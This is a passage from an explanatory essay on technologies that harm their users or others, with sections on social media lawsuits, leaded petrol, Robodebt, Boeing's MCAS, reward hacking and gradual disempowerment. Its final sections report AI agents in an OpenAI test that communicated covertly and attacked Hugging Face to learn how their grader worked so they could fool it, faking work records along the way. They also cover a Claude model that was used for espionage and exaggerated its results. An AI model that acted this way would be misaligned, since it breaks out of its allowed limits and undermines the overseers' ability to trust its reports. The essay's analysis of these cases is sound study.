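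*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) gives a different reason why people use apps they would rather be without, which is that other people use them. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually conclude that the apps were worth at least that much to the students. The researchers then asked about deactivating the other students' accounts as well. On average, students would pay $28 for everyone to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. By this measure, 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

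A student in this position can have perfect self-control and understand the product completely, and still stay because she would miss out if she left alone. Her staying is therefore poor evidence that the platform is good for her, and a competitor with an app that was better for users would struggle to attract her while her friends still used the old one. The amounts are rough because the students were answering about an unlikely event, a whole campus logging off together.

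### The case for the platforms

The largest experiments on feed ranking found less political damage than many critics expected. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to give randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

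In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in force during part of the experiment, so the comparison group did not have Facebook's normal feed. A later experiment on X did detect an effect on attitudes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, which is a small change, but the experiment was short.

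The election experiments provide little evidence about self-control, because they measured political attitudes. But people with the ranked feed stayed on the platforms longer, which supports the critics' account of the mechanism.

Researchers disagree even more about teenagers' mental health. Orben and Przybylski, in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being, and that eating potatoes had nearly as strong a negative association with it. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that combining all types of screen use and both sexes hides a stronger link between social media and depression in girls. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in *Social Media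 and Adolescent Health* (2023) that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population.

Surveys like these can't show whether social media makes people unhappy or unhappy people use more of it. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin avoided this problem in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) by using Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Facebook didn't introduce its news feed until September 2006, after that expansion, so engagement ranking can hardly explain the result. The researchers point instead to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

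On this evidence, social media probably does modest harm to the average young user, though it could seriously harm a minority. The evidence that engagement ranking in particular causes mental illness is much weaker than the evidence that it keeps people on the apps.

The companies respond that exploiting users is bad business. *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), by Meta's analytics team, describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some people far fewer notifications. They used the app less at first, but a year later their use had recovered and then grown. This suggests that the interests of company and user can be closer over a year than over two weeks. A team that ran only a two-week test would have rejected a change that was good for everyone.

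### The lawsuits of 2026

American lawyers have spent several years trying to hold social media companies responsible for the design of their products. A federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over features such as autoplay, notifications and *infinite scroll*, a feed that never ends.

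Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old woman who began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, brought the first such case to reach a jury. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. The Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that jurors split 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages. They awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of it from Meta, and another $3 million as punishment.

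The companies argued that her troubles came from a turbulent childhood, and that her medical records contained no diagnosis of addiction. YouTube said that it was more like television than social media, and that she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for an average of about a minute a day. But her lawyers only had to show that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor", not that the apps were the only cause or even the main one (Huamani and Ortutay, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*, 2026). In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would too (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

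In a larger case, Meta settled with more than fifty state and territorial attorneys general on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. They had accused it of designing its apps to be addictive to children and hiding the risks. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, and Meta (2026) at about $18 billion. Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and six in the morning, and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide the number of likes from them and offer them a feed without personalised recommendations. The judge approved the deal within hours. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) notes that Meta denied the allegations.

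A default limit applies unless a parent removes it, so it doesn't depend on the self-control of the teenager it is meant to protect. Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, which nudged teenagers to close the app, did depend on it. At the trial, the states' lawyers questioned the head of Instagram about the feature, which they said very few teenagers used.

About 30 per cent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making matching payments. If they adopt the limits, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. The argument is convenient for Meta, but it may well be true. If it is, the companies are in much the same position as Bursztyn's students, because each can lose by holding back alone even if they would all lose little by doing so together.

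New Mexico did not join the August settlement, and it has won two cases against Meta. In the child-safety case, a jury found in March that Meta had misled people about how safe its platforms were for young users, and imposed $375 million in penalties. A judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. In October, a judge imposed a much larger penalty of $25 billion in the other case, but that case was about data privacy and content moderation, so it is not evidence about addictive design. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) describes how it grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

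A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, would have been Snap's first before a jury. Snap planned to argue that Snapchat, unlike Instagram, is mainly a messaging service. TikTok and YouTube had already settled, and Meta settled with the second of the two teenagers on 30 October, after jury selection had begun. Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due, so there was no verdict. The terms are confidential, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). A child-safety campaigner told Bansal that Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. That may be so, but companies also settle weak claims to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

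### What the Los Angeles verdict shows about intent

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, even if it didn't want to hurt anyone or notice that it might. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked whether Meta knew "or should it reasonably have known" that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors. A juror who thought nobody at Meta had considered the danger could still have answered yes. The ABA Journal reported that jurors found both companies "knew their designs were dangerous", which goes further than their answer to that question.

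The punitive damages are better evidence of what the companies knew. On a second *Verdict Form*, the jury found by "clear and convincing evidence" that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". California's legal definition of malice, which FindLaw reproduces, covers both intent to injure and despicable conduct with "a willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. Jurors did not have to specify on the form which kind they had found. In June Judge Kuhl upheld the punitive award against Meta on the ground of conscious disregard, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release that quotes her ruling. The release comes from the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm on Kaley's side.

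Conscious disregard means the harm to Kaley was an expected side effect, like the excess nitrogen oxides from Volkswagen's cars. Probably neither company wanted her to be ill, and the jury did not have to decide that either did.

It is harder to say whether the companies used compulsion as a means, as the tobacco companies used nicotine. Kessler made a finding on that point about cigarettes, but the Los Angeles forms had no question about it. YouTube certainly wanted people's time, because Kaley's lawyers showed jurors its old target of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that his company does not design its platforms to maximise time spent, and he disputed internal documents that suggested otherwise. Two jurors said afterwards that they had not liked his testimony.

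But a target for hours of use includes time people enjoy as well as time they spend compulsively. To show that a company used compulsion to meet such a target, a plaintiff would need evidence that the company had learned which hours its users regretted and set out to keep them. The public record contains some such evidence, all of it disputed. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to court filings, people who gave up Facebook for a week in a 2020 Meta study felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that Meta then stopped the research. Meta said it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. Plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March 2027, according to Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat's addictive features*.

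## Products that serve makers and users at the expense of others

People have less control over the products others buy than over those they use themselves. A smoker can at least try to quit, and a student can leave TikTok if enough of her friends leave too, but a family beside a busy road breathes the exhaust whether or not it owns a car. Drivers and oil companies both benefit, so the people who could reduce the pollution have little reason to do so.

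Economists call a harm like the family's an *externality*, an effect of a transaction on someone who isn't party to it. They usually exclude losses that happen only through prices, such as those of a baker whose customers move to a cheaper bakery, because the customers gain. Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that governments could correct harmful externalities with taxes. Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties can sometimes settle the matter themselves. In his example, a farmer could pay the rancher next door to keep fewer cattle, if that cost less than losing the crops the cattle trample. Coase accepted that such bargains become too expensive when a great many people have to agree, as they would for a technology that a whole country uses.

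### Convenience and competitive advantage

People buy harmful products for convenience even when the harm eventually reaches them. Suppose a dirty fuel saves each of a city's million drivers $10 a year, and each driver's exhaust does $50 of damage a year, spread evenly over everyone in the city. A driver bears only about a two-hundredth of a cent of his own damage, so the dirty fuel leaves him almost $10 better off whatever the others choose. If all the drivers use it, each saves $10 and suffers $50 of damage. A ban would benefit every one of them, but none has a reason to change fuel alone.

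A delivery firm that buys cheap, dirty fuel can cut its prices and take customers from its rival, which must then buy the fuel too or shrink. Once both have switched, the advantage is gone, but neither firm can safely switch back alone. Firms in this position may welcome a rule that applies to all of them, whereas a driver who enjoys cheap fuel may see a ban only as a loss.

In both cases the harm gets harder to undo as people come to depend on the product. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* gives the example of American motorways that cut through city neighbourhoods. Federal money is now available to remove the most damaging ones, but too many people rely on them. The essay predicts that many people will likewise embrace even a dangerous AI system "so long as any damaging effects are other people’s problems".

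### Leaded petrol

A petrol engine gets more power from the same fuel if the piston squeezes the fuel and air harder before the spark lights them. In the engines of the early 1920s, some of the mixture tended to ignite by itself, which made a knocking noise, wasted power and could damage the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped the knock, and less than a teaspoon was needed in a gallon of petrol.

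Midgley knew of other ways to reduce knock. That October he had driven a test car on a blend of petrol and ethanol, and benzene made from coal also worked. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* names another, petrol refined to a higher octane rating, which resists knock without an additive. But ethanol had to make up a tenth of the fuel or more, benzene is itself poisonous, and better refining cost money. Lead was cheap, and it was easier to profit from because General Motors could patent its use in petrol, while nobody could patent ethanol. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive.

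Leaded gasoline first poisoned the workers who made it. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that 80 per cent of the workers who fell ill at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey had convulsions, and five died. Others died at plants belonging to General Motors and the chemical company DuPont. The industry blamed the victims for careless working habits, and sales resumed after a brief pause.

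Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about the public. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. At a federal hearing the next month, the industry said it had no substitute, and an Ethyl executive called the additive an "apparent gift of God". A government committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers. In 1926 it reported finding no good reason for a ban, but warned that wider use and longer exposure might give a different result and asked for more publicly funded research.

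Instead the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. Ethyl's medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, ran the leading laboratory. He held that some lead in the body was natural and that it was harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount, so the people Kehoe had treated as normal had already absorbed a great deal of industrial lead.

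Like the excess emissions from Volkswagen's cars, the poisoning was a side effect, since Ethyl would gladly have sold the same additive without it. It is less clear how far the companies expected the poisoning. Henderson had told them what to look for, but they controlled most of the research and would have lost a profitable product if they had found it. So even if they thought the public was safe, the case supports Kasy's argument about whose interests a technology serves.

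By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year, mostly in cities. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first health-based limits in 1973. By then part of the industry had turned against leaded petrol, because car makers needed catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits and lead ruins converters. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded petrol for its own cars.

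*Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (Annest et al., 1983) found that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37 per cent over those four years, in parallel with the amount of lead used in petrol. The industry had claimed that lead in the air contributed almost nothing to people's exposure. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after Midgley's discovery. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

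*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* calls the use of leaded petrol by far the most profound episode of lead exposure in history. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to it, or about 2.6 each. One person would hardly notice such a loss, but if everyone's score fell by 2.6 points, the share of people scoring below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, would rise from about 2.3 to 3.4 per cent.

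Lead also raises blood pressure and contributes to heart disease and strokes in adults. When the last pumps selling leaded petrol closed in 2021, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that the phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, about as many as die in road crashes. That figure comes from a model that applies a few studies to the whole world, and the IQ estimate depends on the assumed harm from a given amount of lead. Either could be wrong by a wide margin. Even half the estimated toll would be among the largest from any single product, although leaded petrol worked well for the people who bought it.

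### Robodebt

Governments also use technology at the expense of the people they govern, who can't switch to another provider. Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. The government announced it in 2015, began it in full in July 2016, and dropped its central method in November 2019. The government was both the maker and the user of the system, which relied on simple arithmetic rather than AI.

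Whiteford (2021), in *Debt by design*, explains the error in that arithmetic. Australia bases each fortnight's benefits on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office records earnings for the year. Robodebt compared the two sets of records. When they didn't match and the person gave no acceptable explanation, it treated the earnings as if they had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts.

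Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those six months. If her employer's return gives only the total for the year, averaging turns it into A$1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. She now seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and the government demands money back.

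Averaging gives the right answer only when a person's income is steady. About half of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied from one payday to the next in 2018, and welfare policy had encouraged claimants to take such work for decades. Before Robodebt, officials looked into each mismatch and could ask the employer for records. Under Robodebt, the department instead asked claimants, who might have to find payslips from five years earlier. The scheme saved on staff partly by shifting this work to claimants without paying them, which was a kind of externality. The change also allowed far more checks, and "debt interventions" rose from 20,000 in one year to nearly 800,000 in the next.

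One former student learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund of about A$1,700. The government said she owed just over A$3,200, plus a 10 per cent penalty for not responding. After she went to court, officials asked her employers for the records, reduced the debt to A$1.48 and later dropped it. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the Federal Court ruled that such debts were unlawful.

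Estimates of the number of victims differ because they count different people. Eureka Street reports that the scheme demanded money from 526,000 people who did not owe it. The government refunded A$746 million to the roughly 381,000 who had paid and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, but more than half the recipients got less than A$300 each, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

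The harm went beyond money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, knew of several people who had killed themselves after receiving these demands. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces findings about what officials knew. A pilot had indicated that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. The proposal to the cabinet's budget committee did not mention averaging and stated that the method for calculating overpayments would not change. In 2017 two departments deceived the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, and one of them concealed 2014 legal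 advice. The Royal Commission referred six people for investigation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

### Whether Robodebt worked as designed

The government expected the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. For a time it seemed to be succeeding, and senior officials reported record savings to the minister. But the scheme cost government agencies A$971 million, and Eureka Street puts the net loss at A$565.2 million, which implies that it saved only about A$406 million before costs. Whiteford considers it a failure even when judged by its own aims.

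Robodebt's harm was still as-designed, even though most of the savings disappeared later because a court intervened. When the demands did the harm, they were advancing the government's aim of collecting money. In the same way, a burglar still broke in for his own benefit even if police make him return the jewels.

Some of the harm came from a malfunction. A whistleblower told the government in January 2017 that the system sometimes counted the same income twice because it failed to match employers correctly. But the averaging was deliberate, and Whiteford reports that nearly 70 per cent of the debts relied on it at least in part.

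A defender of the officials could argue that they wanted to recover genuine overpayments, so the false debts advanced nobody's goal. Robodebt would then resemble Wiener's bottle factory, with the number of debts as the proxy objective. The comparison is fair for a minister who believed the debts were real. But the software did not choose its actions by their results, so it had no goal of its own. People were trying to increase the number of debts, and the Royal Commission found that they measured success by reviews completed and money saved.

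The test used earlier for the council's benches applies here too. If every false debt had vanished in 2016, honest officials would have been relieved, but much of the promised savings would have vanished as well. For anyone who understood this and carried on, the false debts were a means of achieving those savings. Whiteford thinks the government's real problem was its budget deficit, and that it presented the scheme as a way to protect the integrity of the welfare system. The distress of the people who got the letters was a side effect, but after months of press coverage and complaints, officials could hardly claim by early 2017 at the latest that they didn't expect it.

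Robodebt's illegality doesn't change this classification. Parliament's law required the government to prove a debt before collecting it, and the officials who designed Robodebt wanted something the law did not allow. A system can do what its designers want and still break the law, as Volkswagen's software did. Volkswagen had a regulator outside the company, whereas the government was responsible for following its own rules. Legal aid lawyers, the press and the courts stopped Robodebt, all from outside the departments that ran it.

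The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations include publishing the rules behind automated decisions, giving people a clear way to challenge them, and considering a body to audit them. Australia still has no general law of this kind. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from November 2026, describes a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, that the country could repeat the scandal. The example given is a tool that decides how much home care old people receive. It often underestimates their needs, and the staff who assess them may not correct it. A bill on automated decisions has been before the lower house since September.

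### The 2025 espionage campaign

Spying is a purer case of competitive advantage, because one side's gain is the other side's loss. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and the attackers got into a handful of them.

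Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work. The attackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from examining a network to breaking into it. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes on a stage that took Claude one to four hours. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers lied to it about who they were and what the work was for.

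Anthropic did not want the attacks, but they advanced the user's goal, which makes them misuse and therefore as-designed harm. The model failed its users by exaggerating its findings. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. These malfunctions helped the victims because the attackers had to check the results. A more reliable model would have done more harm, which is the kind of success Kateman warned about.

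The evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which benefits if people think its model is powerful and its security team alert. Its report does not name the victims or include the technical traces that other security teams would need to check the account. The rough division of labour is probably right, since Anthropic could see what the users asked for and how fast the requests arrived, but the attackers' identity is harder to judge.

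Anthropic argues that it should go on releasing such models because defenders need the same abilities. That may well be true, but it also shows how competition removes the reason to stop. A state that expects its rivals to spy with AI wants AI too, and so do the organisations that state might attack. Each attack increases demand for the technology that made it easier. The people whose records are stolen have no say in these decisions.

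### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same pressures could cause humanity to permanently lose control of its future, even if no AI system rebels and no group uses AI to seize power. People would hand over one task after another because they wanted to, or because their competitors already had. This is a structural risk, since the danger comes from the incentives that AI creates.

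The argument begins with the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human beings tolerably well. People keep them that way partly deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but these systems also need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

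If AI can do nearly all the work that companies and states now need people for, and do it better and more cheaply, they will no longer need those people. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments will outperform one that waits for a committee, and investors will move their money to it. A state that gets most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. These problems also reinforce one another, because companies that have grown rich through AI can spend money on changing laws and public opinion. Eventually people might be unable to influence any important decision.

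Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably but have little say in how the world develops. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner, because people would still be harmed by one another's decisions, as drivers are by one another's exhaust. Economists wouldn't count the loss of wages alone as an externality, because it is a price effect, but the loss of political power that comes with it is more than a price effect.

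Oil-rich states offer some evidence about how governments behave when they don't depend on their citizens' taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that becoming dependent on oil did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Even oil states need people to staff the police and the army, so they can't show what would happen if AI did those jobs.

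The weakest premise is that people will fail to stop the process while they still can. Jedlička (2026) disputes it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that the argument includes only feedback loops that make the problem worse and omits the conflict and organised resistance that new technologies have often provoked. He also notes that people respond to what they *expect* a technology to do. A public that fears losing its jobs to AI could start a serious political fight long before the jobs have gone.

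The objection is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the danger and coordinate. They answer that people would resist through the same institutions that AI is weakening. Voters could use the state to protect wages, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence the state. Warning signs could also come late. In a simplified model from the paper, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse only near the end, so workers might feel better off for most of the time when they could still act. As the Mercatus Center essay points out, AI will also have many powerful defenders among those who benefit from it.

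These replies show only that resistance could fail. The story holds only if the benefits keep people content, or competition keeps them divided, until they have lost their influence. Jedlička's argument requires only that one large country, or a group of them, react strongly and early enough to change the course of events. He does not show that such a reaction would succeed, and he says it could itself be disruptive.

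Leaded petrol and Robodebt give each side some support. People eventually stopped both harms, which had suited their makers, but they relied on regulators and courts that still answered to the public. Robodebt's victims received letters stating how much they supposedly owed, and the scheme ended within about four years. The harm from leaded petrol was invisible to the people it affected, and the United States took 71 years to ban it after Henderson's warning, although the government had the power to act throughout. People will probably fight a loss of influence to AI early if it is as noticeable as losing a job, but Kulveit and colleagues have the better case if it is as hard to notice as air getting slightly dirtier each year.

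## Systems that act against the people who use them

Some machines work against the people operating them, unlike the obedient AI systems in the argument about gradual disempowerment. They can do so for different reasons, only one of which involves a goal that no person has.

Suppose a courier presses the accelerator of a hired van on a motorway and the van slows down. The cause could be a blocked fuel filter, which would be a malfunction. The hire company might also have fitted a limiter that cuts the engine's power above a certain speed. The van would then be overriding the courier as the company specified, and any resulting harm would be as-designed. A third cause is hypothetical, at least for vans. The company might have trained the van's software to bring vehicles back undamaged, and the software might have learned to avoid damage by barely letting the van move. Neither the courier nor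 the company would want such a van, because she couldn't make her deliveries in it and wouldn't hire it again.

A dirty filter, a speed limiter and software with the goal of keeping a van slow could all feel the same to the courier driving it, but she could tell them apart by interfering. An ordinary van speeds up once she changes the filter or disconnects the limiter. If she disconnects the limiter and the van starts showing false tyre warnings, and when she ignores the warnings it directs her down roads full of traffic lights, its software is choosing whatever keeps it slow. So one test of whether a system has a goal is to block the way it is bringing about an outcome and see whether it finds a new way to the same outcome.

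In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James contrasted iron filings with Romeo. The filings move towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or finds another way round. James thought that choosing means to an end was the mark of a mind, but a system can do this without being conscious. A chess program compares moves by how likely they are to lead to a win, so when its attack fails on one side of the board, it starts another elsewhere. It has a goal in the sense used here, whether or not it feels anything about winning.

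A system that finds another way to an outcome when the first is blocked passes the test for having a goal, but the test doesn't show whose goal it is. A satnav that finds another road when the police close the first one is doing what the driver wants. To identify contrary-goal harm, we also have to ask whether the maker or the user wanted the outcome. The test can also give wrong answers. A printer that switches to the cable when the wireless link fails may only be following two steps that a programmer wrote, and a system that does have a goal may fail the test because it isn't capable enough to find another way.

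### Boeing's MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose is already high, these engines tend to push it higher, bringing the plane closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down.

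Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like the older planes, partly so that airlines would not have to train their pilots in a simulator. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the MAX required that training.

The plane had two sensors measuring the angle at which air met the wings, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. The committee found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether this left the plane vulnerable if a sensor failed. Boeing kept this design, made MCAS more powerful so that it would work at low speeds, and left it out of the pilots' manual.

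On 29 October 2018 the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high from takeoff in Jakarta. MCAS responded as if the plane were about to stall and pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. The captain could stop it with switches under his thumb, but it started again five seconds after he let go. He countered it more than twenty times. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stops the tail from forcing the nose down, but Boeing had disabled that safeguard for MCAS. The false reading also set off several other warnings, which made it harder to work out what was wrong. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

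Another crew had flown the same plane with the same faulty sensor the night before. They switched off the motor that moves the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing told pilots to do this, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 tried it on 10 March 2019. By then their plane was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. When the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

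MCAS repeatedly counteracted its pilots' inputs, but always with the same movement. When the earlier Lion Air crew switched off the motor, MCAS had no other way to lower the nose and could not look for one. It therefore fails the test for having a goal of its own. Starting again after five seconds is a kind of persistence, but an alarm clock with a snooze button also starts again after a set time.

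MCAS malfunctioned in both crashes, because it was meant to prevent stalls and neither plane was close to stalling when it first acted. Pushing the nose down served no goal of Boeing, the airlines or the pilots. But Boeing chose to let MCAS override the pilots, and without that power a faulty sensor would have been a nuisance. Boeing also chose to keep quiet about MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its regulator, about the software.

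Boeing fixed MCAS with fairly ordinary engineering. The new version compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show a high angle, and cannot push harder than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Engineers who restrict a system like this do not have to worry that it will look for a way around the restriction.

### How training can produce unwanted goals

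Boeing's engineers wrote out the conditions under which MCAS would act, whereas developers of modern AI models mostly shape behaviour by training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task and a scoring program rates the attempt. The training software then adjusts the model to make whatever earned a high score more likely. If the scoring program checks only the result, it can't distinguish a model that did the task from one that found another way to score.

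*Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing the task. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave a well-known example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove the boat in circles to hit them. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the same example to help explain a much more serious case.

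Even when the scoring is correct, a model can learn a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in later use. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The model had learned to go right, and training had not corrected this because going right had always led to the coin.

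Neither program harmed anyone, but both had goals that their makers did not share. The CoinRun character also passes the blocked-route test in a simple way, since it got past obstacles in levels it had never seen. To fix their programs, Clark and Amodei needed a better scoring rule, while Langosco and colleagues needed more varied training levels. A large model that has learned thousands of tasks may have either problem or both, and it can be hard to tell which.

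### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task by itself, running commands on a computer and reading the results. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a *flag*, a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

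OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. They were working for METR, which evaluates AI systems, though one came from Redwood Research, another research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents found one another through an internal store of software packages. They used it as a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

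The agents were not mainly trying to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, and concluded that the scoring program would check their records and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They hoped to find out from Hugging Face's files how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. ("Concluded" and "hoped" describe what the agents wrote in their step-by-step reasoning and then acted on, not any feelings they may have had.)

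METR used an AI model to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classed 97 as interested in the scoring program, and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The scoring program was the main motive for about 60 per cent. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack gained them nothing.

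The agents' behaviour clearly meets the blocked-route test. When they thought the scoring program would reject their flags, some tried other methods, which had little in common except that each might have led to a pass. Some tried to replace the software they had been told to attack with an easier version, while others tried to fake the records of their work or interfere with the scoring.

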